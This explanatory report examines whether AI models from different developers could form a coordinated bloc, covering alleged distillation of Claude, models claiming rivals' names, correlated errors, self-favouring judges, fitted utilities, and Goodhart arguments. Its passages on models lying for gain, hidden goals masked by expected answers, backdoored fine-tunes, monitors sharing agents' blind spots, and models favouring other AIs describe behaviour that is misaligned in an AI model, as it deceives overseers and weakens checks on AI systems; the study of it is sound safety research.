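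The best independent evidence comes from a Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, and found companies and universities using OpenAI's models and other US tools to build training data for Qwen and other systems. This confirms that the practice is widespread, but not Anthropic's exchange counts or its attributions to particular companies, because no outside party has published the server logs, account records or training data needed to check them. No one has measured how much a model such as Kimi K3 derives from Claude.

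### Bought transcripts and borrowed graders

A developer can get a rival model's outputs without querying the model itself. Many users in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude reach it through proxy services, some of which save and sell the conversations. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on transcripts it had bought this way. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, and that the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

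Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly obtained transcripts from their own customers. In ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and presented the replies as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

Other models can also serve as graders. In some of its requests, DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric, so Claude worked as a reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. In a project on hacking skills, Zhipu's researchers wrote exercises from public data on software vulnerabilities, had another US developer's leading model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. A Zhipu model trained on the results would have learned from models from two rival lineages.

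Openly published models have had mixed lineages for years. In 2023 Lewis Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face built Zephyr from a base model by the French company Mistral. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations generated by ChatGPT, then used a dataset of 64,000 prompts to train it to prefer answers that GPT-4 had rated highly. Zephyr's initial weights therefore came from Mistral, its conversational style from ChatGPT and its standard for good answers from GPT-4. Its lineage is better documented than that of any of the disputed cases because its makers described each step.

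### Common base models and a common web

DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1 in January 2025. It made them by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had written. When two companies build on the same Qwen model, their products share an ancestor, even if the companies are rivals. Companies well beyond China use such models too. According to the Commerce Ministry's statement, nearly 200 US startups asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models.

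Developers that share neither weights nor transcripts still collect much of the same web text for training, and AI systems now write a good deal of that text. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models had written or substantially modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024, and about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases. These estimates are based on changes in word frequencies, a method that is more reliable for large collections than for single documents.

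The post *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* searched the pretraining data of OLMo-3, an open model, and found 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek. Some of the documents contain whole conversations with a named chatbot. A base model trained on them learns how these assistants write, and which style goes with which name, before its developer trains it to be an assistant. When asked about its identity, OLMo-3's larger base model claimed to be a GPT model in 25.6% of answers and Claude in 4.0%.

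### Models that give a rival's name

Users have often taken a model identifying itself as another model as proof of distillation. The post *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Kimi K3, with no system prompt, called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs on 17 July 2026. Three days later it called itself Kimi every time, which suggests that Moonshot had changed how it served the model.

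Kimi K3 could call itself Claude because it was trained on Claude's answers, but ordinary web text could also cause this. *Some models don't identify with their official name* explains that almost all early models called themselves ChatGPT because their training data contained hardly any other examples of an AI assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, and the amount of text by DeepSeek on the Chinese web may be enough to explain it. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude, some of the answers that named Claude may have come from Claude itself. Researchers could rule this out by running Kimi K3 on their own computers, since its weights are public.

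The same post summarises tests by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. When he wrote the start of K3's reply, K3 continued with dated version names for Claude models, which programmers use to request a particular release. Claude does not use these names for itself, so K3 probably learned them from code or from records of requests. Those records could be Moonshot's own or from the public web.

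*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* shows that a small amount of distillation can make a model identify itself as another developer's model. The experimenters had several models answer 1,000 everyday questions and discarded answers that named a model or a company. They then fine-tuned open models on the remaining answers and asked them 22 questions about their identity, eight times each. The larger OLMo-3 base model claimed to be Claude 2.8% of the time after training on answers written by people, and 52.8% of the time after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised its rate of claiming to be GPT from 45.5% to 70.5%.

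Most of the effect came from the style of Claude's answers. When another model rewrote them in broken "caveman" English, the effect nearly disappeared in two of the three models tested, though DeepSeek-V3.1 kept a little under half of it. The effect was also weak when Gemini, DeepSeek or GPT-5.5 was the teacher, and the experiment used only one training run per combination. Even so, training on a thousand harmless answers could lead a model to call itself by a rival's name, so the name alone is weak evidence that its developer harvested millions of answers.

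### Style, skill and values

Style passes most easily from one model to another. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters at first thought the imitations nearly as good as the original. More careful tests showed that the imitations had learned ChatGPT's style but had closed little of the gap in factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving.

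Models from different developers still write in recognisably different ways. In 2025, Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart answers by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and it was right 97.1% of the time. The differences remained when another model rewrote or translated the text. Distillation had therefore not made these lineages indistinguishable, although the study predates the largest alleged distillation campaigns.

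Skills also transfer from one model to another when the training data include the first model's reasoning. DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. It scored 47.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% after training on R1's written reasoning instead. This helps explain why the accused developers wanted Claude's reasoning as well as its final answers. Anthropic says it found gains in its own research even in subjects that the harvested exchanges barely covered.

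A model often gains less skill from another model's grades than from that model's worked examples. Archit Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that training on GPT-4's answers alone often worked better than training on a weaker model's answers and then using GPT-4 for feedback. But grades can also pass on the grader's preferences. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues showed the same year that models used as judges tend to prefer their own writing, so a model trained on Claude's grades may drift toward answers that Claude would have given. A developer can limit this with a precise rubric, but the grader still has to decide whatever the rubric leaves open.

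The evidence on values is mixed. One of the Qwen models that learned to call itself Claude was also asked 20 politically sensitive questions about China. Training on Claude's everyday answers had raised the rate at which it claimed to be Claude from 4.0% to 40.3%, yet it called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, whereas Claude hedged. But the training data contained nothing about politics, so this was a weak test of how millions of more varied exchanges might affect a model's values.

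*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* compares two models whose developers Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude. It tests them in situations where they could gain something by lying, such as claiming to have read a document in order to be hired. With no system prompt, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 lied 63–69% of the time and Kimi K3 only about 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were also near zero. Kimi's honesty could come from Claude, but its score is just as close to GPT-5.2's, and GLM's result shows that alleged access to Claude does not guarantee the same behaviour.

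GLM did change when told "you are Claude". Its rate of lying fell to 22%, and its rate of uncensored answers on sensitive Chinese topics rose from 17% to 85%. But other assistant identities also reduced lying, to 20–40%, and telling GLM that a Western company had made it raised uncensored answers to 62–81%. When told it was Claude, GLM also used "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, compared with 1% for the real Claude. GLM seems to have learned a stereotype of Claude rather than Claude's values. Kimi's style and honesty hardly changed under the same instruction.

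A model that calls itself by another model's name could still matter for coordination if models identify with every system that has the same name. For example, a Qwen model that identifies as Claude might consider real Claude models part of itself, while keeping Qwen's view on Taiwan. So far, the experiments have measured only how such models describe themselves, not whether they help one another.

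### Why a different base model blocks only hidden traits

Subliminal learning is much weaker between different base models, and the theorem behind it gives a guarantee only when the teacher and student start from the same weights. If two students start from different weights, training on the same list of numbers might slightly increase one's preference for owls and slightly reduce the other's, and these effects may cancel out over thousands of training steps.

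A student model can learn behaviour that is visible in its teacher's text, whatever weights the student began with. If Qwen is trained on Claude's answers and those answers show how to debug a program, the training loss directly measures how well Qwen reproduces the debugging steps, and training reduces that loss. Qwen can learn a flattering tone or a habit of cheating on tests in the same way, if the text shows them.

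The identity experiment shows that a different base does not block every hidden trait. The names passed to models with different bases even though the training answers contained no names, apparently because those models had been trained on the same web text and already associated Claude's manner with the word "Claude". The names did not transfer to Pythia, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT, and the effect was stronger in models with more recent data. Any trait firmly associated with a recognisable style on the web might spread in the same way, even if the original model doesn't have it.

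### What keeps lineages apart

Developers have commercial reasons to stop others from copying their models. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing products. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, and requires some suspicious accounts to verify their identity. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's early evidence suggested that its new safeguards cut the amount of data collected by distillers by 90% to 99%. But the same article describes anonymous claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the claims are true, the safeguards changed which lineages were mixing but did not stop distillation.

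Some companies choose not to distill rival models. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred the company's researchers from doing so and accepted slower progress as a result.

Each developer also runs its own reinforcement learning, which can make two models trained on the same teacher model's outputs diverge. This process is not fully independent, since Alibaba allegedly used Claude to help build its training environments and Zhipu used it to write tasks and filter data. A rival's model can therefore influence a new model's reinforcement learning as well as the text it is trained on.

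Models also differ because their developers write different specifications of their character. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out an order of authority among the company's rules, the businesses that deploy its models and their users. Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on Claude's judgment and values. Chinese developers have to satisfy their government's rules on political speech, and Qwen gave no uncensored answers on politically sensitive topics under any identity the experimenters assigned to it. A developer can also use a rival's model to teach its own models values that the rival's model lacks. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

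## How similar are current models in errors, judgments and values?

Shared lineage is only a reason to expect two models to be alike. Researchers can also measure similarity directly by giving many models the same exam questions, answers to grade and choices between outcomes. A bloc of models would depend on shared goals, but most of the evidence concerns mistakes and judgments because goals are harder to measure.

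### Correcting agreement for chance

Two accurate models agree most of the time even if they have nothing else in common, because both are usually right. Suppose each answers 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Error consistency, a measure that Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, removes this expected agreement:

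κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually match on 88% of the questions, κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would. Two weaker models that each get half the questions right would match on 50% by chance. If they match on 70% instead, κ is 0.40, so their mistakes overlap more than the stronger pair's, even though they agree less often.

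Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that keeps the formula but calculates observed and chance agreement differently. In CAPA, observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it gives to the options, averaged over all questions.

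Suppose one model gives a question's two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another model gives them 51% and 49%. Their probabilities are nearly identical, but their top choices differ, so a measure based on top choices would record complete disagreement. CAPA records an agreement of 0.50. If one model instead gives 99% and 1% and the other gives 51% and 49%, their top choices match, but CAPA still records an agreement of only 0.51.

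For expected agreement, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let *k* be the number of options in a question:

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) × average of 1/(*k* − 1)

If two independent models both average 0.9 on four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. The last term assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Real exam questions often include one tempting wrong answer, which models with nothing else in common can both choose. A positive score may therefore partly reflect how people wrote the questions.

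### Mistakes in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. It uses published answers from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. On Hugging Face, pairs chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On HELM, where each question had three wrong options, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33.3% at random.

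Related models agreed more often. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's rate of agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Accuracy also mattered on HELM, where sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. Also on HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, so shared errors may also help reveal undisclosed lineage.

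Goel and colleagues also found, in 130 models, that CAPA, a measure of how similar models' mistakes are after adjusting for their accuracy, rose with accuracy. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its band from other developers. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and they found that harder questions explained little of it.

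Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for wrong answers that many models choose. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks and asked every question five times. For each pair of models, they estimated the expected agreement from how often the other 36 models, when wrong, gave the same wrong answer to the same question. Suppose each model in a pair is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 17.6% (0.09/0.51) of the questions that at least one of them misses. If wrong models choose the same option 60% of the time, the expected rate of identical errors is 17.6% × 0.6 = 10.6%. An observed rate of 22% would then give a κ of (0.22 − 0.106)/(1 − 0.106), or about 0.13.

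Tieman and Markou also measured how alike the models' writing was by compressing pairs of texts together, since texts that share patterns compress into a smaller file. Average κ, which measures agreement in errors beyond a chance baseline, was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar. The baseline allows for some wrong options being more tempting than others, but it assumes each model's errors are spread evenly across easy and hard questions. Hard questions could therefore account for much of the remaining agreement. The difference in κ between pairs with similar and dissimilar writing is better evidence that particular models are alike.

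Copies of a model make much more similar mistakes than different models do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Errors in two separate answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than unrelated ones. A check flagged the answer key as possibly wrong on 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions hardly changed how much error the models shared.

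Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this applies to people too.

Asking more models may not help when they make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

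Shared errors can also have trivial causes. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounted for such preferences when it compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 science questions. In one comparison, both models missed only 12 questions, and the result was not statistically significant.

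### How models judge one another

Developers use models to grade other models' work, so a judge that favours related models could overlook their faults. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. With the models' accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

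Kim and colleagues describe how a judge model that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct, and so overrate weaker models that make the same mistake. This requires neither loyalty nor information about which model wrote the answer. A monitor with the same blind spots as the agents it checks could overlook their errors even if its goals were entirely different.

Frontier models still show some favouritism towards their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had a panel of eight models, including Claude Opus 5, rank one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Answer quality, the order of the answers and explicit knowledge of who wrote them did not explain the gap. But judges from different developers also agreed a good deal, and Opus 5's answers came first in 69.3% of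 all judgments.

Favouritism toward a whole family of models is harder to establish, because the family's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews attempts to separate favouritism from differences in quality, including a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues that found judges favoured models from their own family even when they had to follow a rubric.

Another test measures whether judges make the same mistakes on answers none of them wrote. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges pick the better answer in each pair, identified errors using reference labels, and measured the correlation between the judges' errors. They converted this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF are two collections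 of labelled answer pairs.

| Judges | Accuracy on RewardBench | Error correlation on RewardBench | Equivalent independent judges | Error correlation on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 0.60 |

The three judges from rival developers therefore provided less independent evidence than the three from Google. When Hossain and colleagues compared all six frontier judges in pairs, the average error correlation was 0.42 across developers and 0.40 within Google, so having the same developer made little difference to how much their errors overlapped. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open judge was only 0.07.

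Wrong reference labels could produce much of this correlation, because accurate judges would all appear to err on the mislabeled pairs. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently and actually misjudges 4% of the pairs. Each judge would then appear about 92% accurate, much like the three in the table, and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among their weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that the test is only weak evidence against this explanation for the frontier judges.

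The result on PKU-SafeRLHF is more relevant to values because its labels record preferences rather than facts. The frontier judges' accuracy fell to 71% on this dataset, but GPT, Claude and Grok still disagreed with the labels on many of the same pairs. Many of these "errors" may therefore reflect a view that the three models share and the labellers did not. Reinforcement learning alone may not explain this overlap. When Hossain and colleagues used it to train three small models as judges, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

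Judges from different developers can still disagree. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that three of the four judges it examined were biased by an answer's length, while Skywork was not. In a larger test, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decide whether 5,000 answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, but after correction for chance, agreement among the three was only 0.42. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. Most disagreements came from different readings of the rules. For example, o3 accepted a homeschool science course that left out evolution and climate change because it contained nothing false, but Claude considered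 the omission itself inaccurate.

### Utilities from forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared values more directly by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. Models had to answer with only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question several times with the options in both orders.

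They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In their version, called a Thurstonian model, the utility of each outcome follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If no set of means and variances matches the choices well, the model has no consistent ranking.

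Larger models had more consistent rankings, with fewer cycles in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples formed a cycle. Larger models' utilities were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between models' vectors of 500 utilities rose with scale, even across different model families. They suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the main cause.

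Some of this convergence could come from better measurement. When small models answer inconsistently, their fitted utilities contain a lot of noise, which lowers the measured correlation between them. Suppose two models' true utilities have a correlation of 0.9. If half the variation in each set of measurements is noise, the measured correlation will be about 0.45. If only 5% is noise, it will be about 0.86. Similarity would then appear to increase with scale even if the underlying values did not change.

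The choice of outcomes also affects how similar models appear. The list includes an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, which almost any assistant would rank near the bottom. A few outcomes like this can make two sets of utilities look alike, much as easy questions make accurate models agree. Test scores can be corrected for this because each question has a right answer, but values have no comparable baseline.

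Some of the fitted preferences are relevant to whether models might side with one another. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues also scored outcomes by how much each would spread AIs similar to the model. Models moderately tended to prefer higher-scoring outcomes, although the researchers call this part preliminary. No one appears to have repeated the convergence test on the frontier models of 2026.

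### Hard choices between values

Models that rank most outcomes alike may still disagree when two good principles conflict. Zhang and colleagues drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against the other. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wanted a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve a company's computing costs. The researchers scored the answers of twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

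In more than 220,000 cases, at least two models differed significantly, and in more than 70,000 most of the models diverged. Claude models more often put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models emphasised efficiency. Gemini and Grok showed more emotional depth. Differences in other values did not clearly follow developer. For example, some models expressed concern for business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others.

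Models from the same developer also disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found 9,245 distinct scenarios on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet gave very different answers, and 21,953 on which OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did. Some of the differences between the Claude models came from a separate safety filter that blocked Opus's answers on biology, so those differences are not evidence about the values in the models' weights.

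These disagreement counts do not measure how often models differ in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to provoke conflict. They also used Claude 4 Opus to write the scoring guides and classify the answers, so how it interpreted each value affected the scores. The comparison predates the current generation of models, but GLM and Kimi behaved very differently in the 2026 tests of lying for gain, which suggests that at least some newer models still differ in character.

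The results from forced choices and from hard requests are compatible. Two models can assign nearly the same utilities to 500 outcomes and still make opposite choices between two outcomes that are close in value. If one model rates honesty at 1.0 and obedience at 0.9, and another reverses these numbers, their overall rankings will hardly differ, but they will treat the user with the board meeting differently.

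### Do models share a picture of the world?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a common picture of the world, even if the models have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. One test gives two models the same inputs and lists which inputs each model represents as most similar to each other. If both models place "violin" closest to "cello" and "viola", their lists for "violin" overlap. Other tests compare how each model arranges the whole set of inputs, including how far apart they are.

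Larger models can score higher on such tests for purely statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected for this by shuffling which inputs corresponded and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the trend toward greater similarity in how models arrange inputs overall, including the distances between them. Models still became more similar in which inputs they placed close together.

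*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the reported link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models held only for a neighbour-based measure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that measured similarity might come from accidental correlations rather than from representations of the same reality. It suggests testing what models do with their representations in particular tasks.

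Mazeika and colleagues speculate that representations of value may converge as representations of fact do, but the evidence on neighbours does not establish this. A common picture of the world could help models understand each other's signals, as Hebbar suggested, but the models could still have quite different aims, just as a burglar and a security guard may have the same accurate map of a building.

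### From answers to goals

A model's stated preference may depend on how someone asks. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by translating their questions into six other languages, rewording them, adding typing errors, replacing the labels "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placing the questions after long stretches of programming work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. However, combining results from both orders of the options can hide a strong effect of order, because a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent. The published checks covered only those two models, both from OpenAI.

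Telling a model to adopt a character can change its preferences more deeply than rewording a prompt does. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used choices among 6,000 tasks to fit separate utilities for a model's default Assistant and six other personas. The personas preferred different kinds of task, and the utilities of an "evil" persona were negatively correlated with those of several others. Most comparisons between developers' models test only the Assistant, so they could miss a harmful persona that two models share or a difference that appears only in unusual contexts.

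Stated choices may not predict behaviour either. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer freely, for example about which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with their highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. This is evidence of some connection, but a model gives up nothing by naming a painting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour. The utilities in that study were very orderly, and models almost always gave higher utility to saving more members of the same group. An orderly ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model will work to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

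Developers also reward many of the same answers, since they generally want an assistant that gets facts right, grades fairly and prefers less poverty to more. A model with any hidden goal could give those answers too, to keep developers from removing the goal. Two such models might agree on every test but have incompatible goals. Conversely, models with the same final goal might disagree about a medical answer or a business plan because they have different information.

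Even if models' utilities really match, the models may not share a goal. Mazeika and colleagues used many outcomes that begin with "You", such as "You receive $500,000" and "You become the Chief Technology Officer of Google". Preferences for these outcomes are indexical, so models that share them could still be rivals. Preferences for other outcomes, such as Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs, are closer to impersonal. The published similarity scores combine both kinds of outcome, but researchers could fit utilities to each kind separately and check whether both converge.

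## Would small differences in values lead related AIs into conflict?

Two related AI systems may have similar but not identical goals. A fine-tuned model could keep all but one of its parent's main goals, and the goals of copies that keep separate memories could slowly diverge. Whether such systems could still form a bloc depends on how much each would lose if the other achieved its goals. According to one well-known argument in AI safety, a powerful enough system could make that loss almost total, however small the difference in goals.

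### The fragility of value

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument about human values in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagined a mind with every human value except boredom, which might replay one highly optimised experience forever. A mind that valued enjoyable feelings, but not what those feelings are about, might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Yudkowsky thought that one omission of this kind could make the whole future worthless, although he added that not every omission would.

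The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more general version of this reasoning, called extremal Goodhart, in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Two utility functions may be correlated across the options an agent ordinarily meets, but the correlation may break down across the far larger space that a far more powerful agent searches. If it does, the best option under one function will, on average, be worth no more under the other than a random arrangement of the universe's matter, which most people would consider worthless.

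Carlsmith asks why this reasoning should apply only to AIs. Some of his friends would be content with a future of perfect experiences inside machines, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want more happiness and less suffering, are very similar to negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, the first group would seek a universe of bliss and the second an empty one. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then split toward opposite ends of the region.

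Someone who took this reasoning to its limit would trust nobody else with the future, not even themselves after reading a book that slightly changed their values. By the same logic, two copies with identical weights but different notes would be a danger to each other.

Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He says the argument is not conclusive because it would have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down, and he expects that many people would use such power far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips. A reader of the essay pointed out that if differences in values made other agents a threat, ordinary population growth should be bad for everyone already alive. This objection suggests that related AIs could tolerate their differences as long as none of them dominated the rest, but it does not refute the original argument, which concerns an agent with nearly unlimited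 power.

### Differences that stay small

Let A and B be two related systems with impersonal goals, and suppose that A chooses from a set of *N* options. Each system gives every option a value, measured in standard deviations above or below the average option. If the two sets of values follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation ρ, then an option that A values at *a* is worth ρ*a* to B on average. Therefore:

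average value to B of A's favourite = ρ × average value to B of its own favourite

With a correlation of 0.99, A's favourite option gives B 99% of what B's own favourite would have given it. This percentage is the same however many options are searched. Among a million options, B's favourite would be about 4.86 standard deviations above average for B, and A's favourite would be about 4.81 above.

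The systems would still agree less about the best options than about options in general. The correlation is 0.99 across all options, but about 0.91 among A's top 1% and about 0.79 among its top one in 3.5 million.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, describe this pattern as benign. They write the valuation that an agent maximises as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is a second valuation and ξ is the difference. Here *M* is A's valuation and *G* is B's. If *G* and ξ are jointly Gaussian and *G* varies more than ξ, the average value of *G* among options with *M* above a high threshold *m* is approximately

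*m*(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

where *a* and *b* are now the variances of *G* and ξ, and *c* is their covariance. In the example above, these are 1, 0.02 and −0.01, so the result is 0.99*m*. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the correlation among the top options falls toward zero as *m* rises, while *G* itself keeps rising. Two systems like this might disagree constantly about which excellent option to choose, but each would lose very little by giving way.

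### Rare but very large differences

A much worse kind of difference is also possible with a correlation of 0.99. Suppose A and B agree exactly except on one option in a million, which A values either 142 standard deviations more than B does or 142 less, with equal probability. The correlation is still 0.99. If A searches a thousand options, it will almost certainly find none of these exceptions. If it searches ten million, it will find about five that it overvalues by B's standards, and it will choose one of them. On average, B will value that option only a little over 1 standard deviation above the mean, while B's own favourite would be about 5.3 above.

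Related models could plausibly behave alike on nearly every input and very differently on a few. A fine-tune with a backdoor differs from its parent in this way, and conditional misalignment follows a similar pattern.

In this example, the exceptions all have the same size, so a long enough search would find some that B also values highly. This need not happen if the difference has a heavy-tailed distribution, which gives extreme values much more probability than a bell curve does. However far A searches, there are still rarer and larger differences to find. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what follows in a paper about reward models. Let *V* be an option's value to B, let *X* be the difference, and let A value the option at *V* + *X*. If *V* and *X* are independent and *X* has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold *t* increases,

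E[*V* | *X* + *V* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*]

In other words, the options that A values most are worth no more to B, on average, than a random option. Carlsmith described this outcome informally. It happens because a very large total usually comes from one very large part, and the heavy-tailed part, *X*, is much more likely to be that part. If the tail of *X* is light enough instead, and *V* has no upper limit, the average value to B of A's top options rises without limit.

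*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates when optimizing a proxy becomes counterproductive for the true goal. If the two have a correlation of 0.99 and the difference between them is heavy-tailed, selecting anything narrower than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. With Gaussian distributions, the paper's rule of thumb implies that a correlation of 0.99 remains useful up to roughly the top one option in 50 billion.

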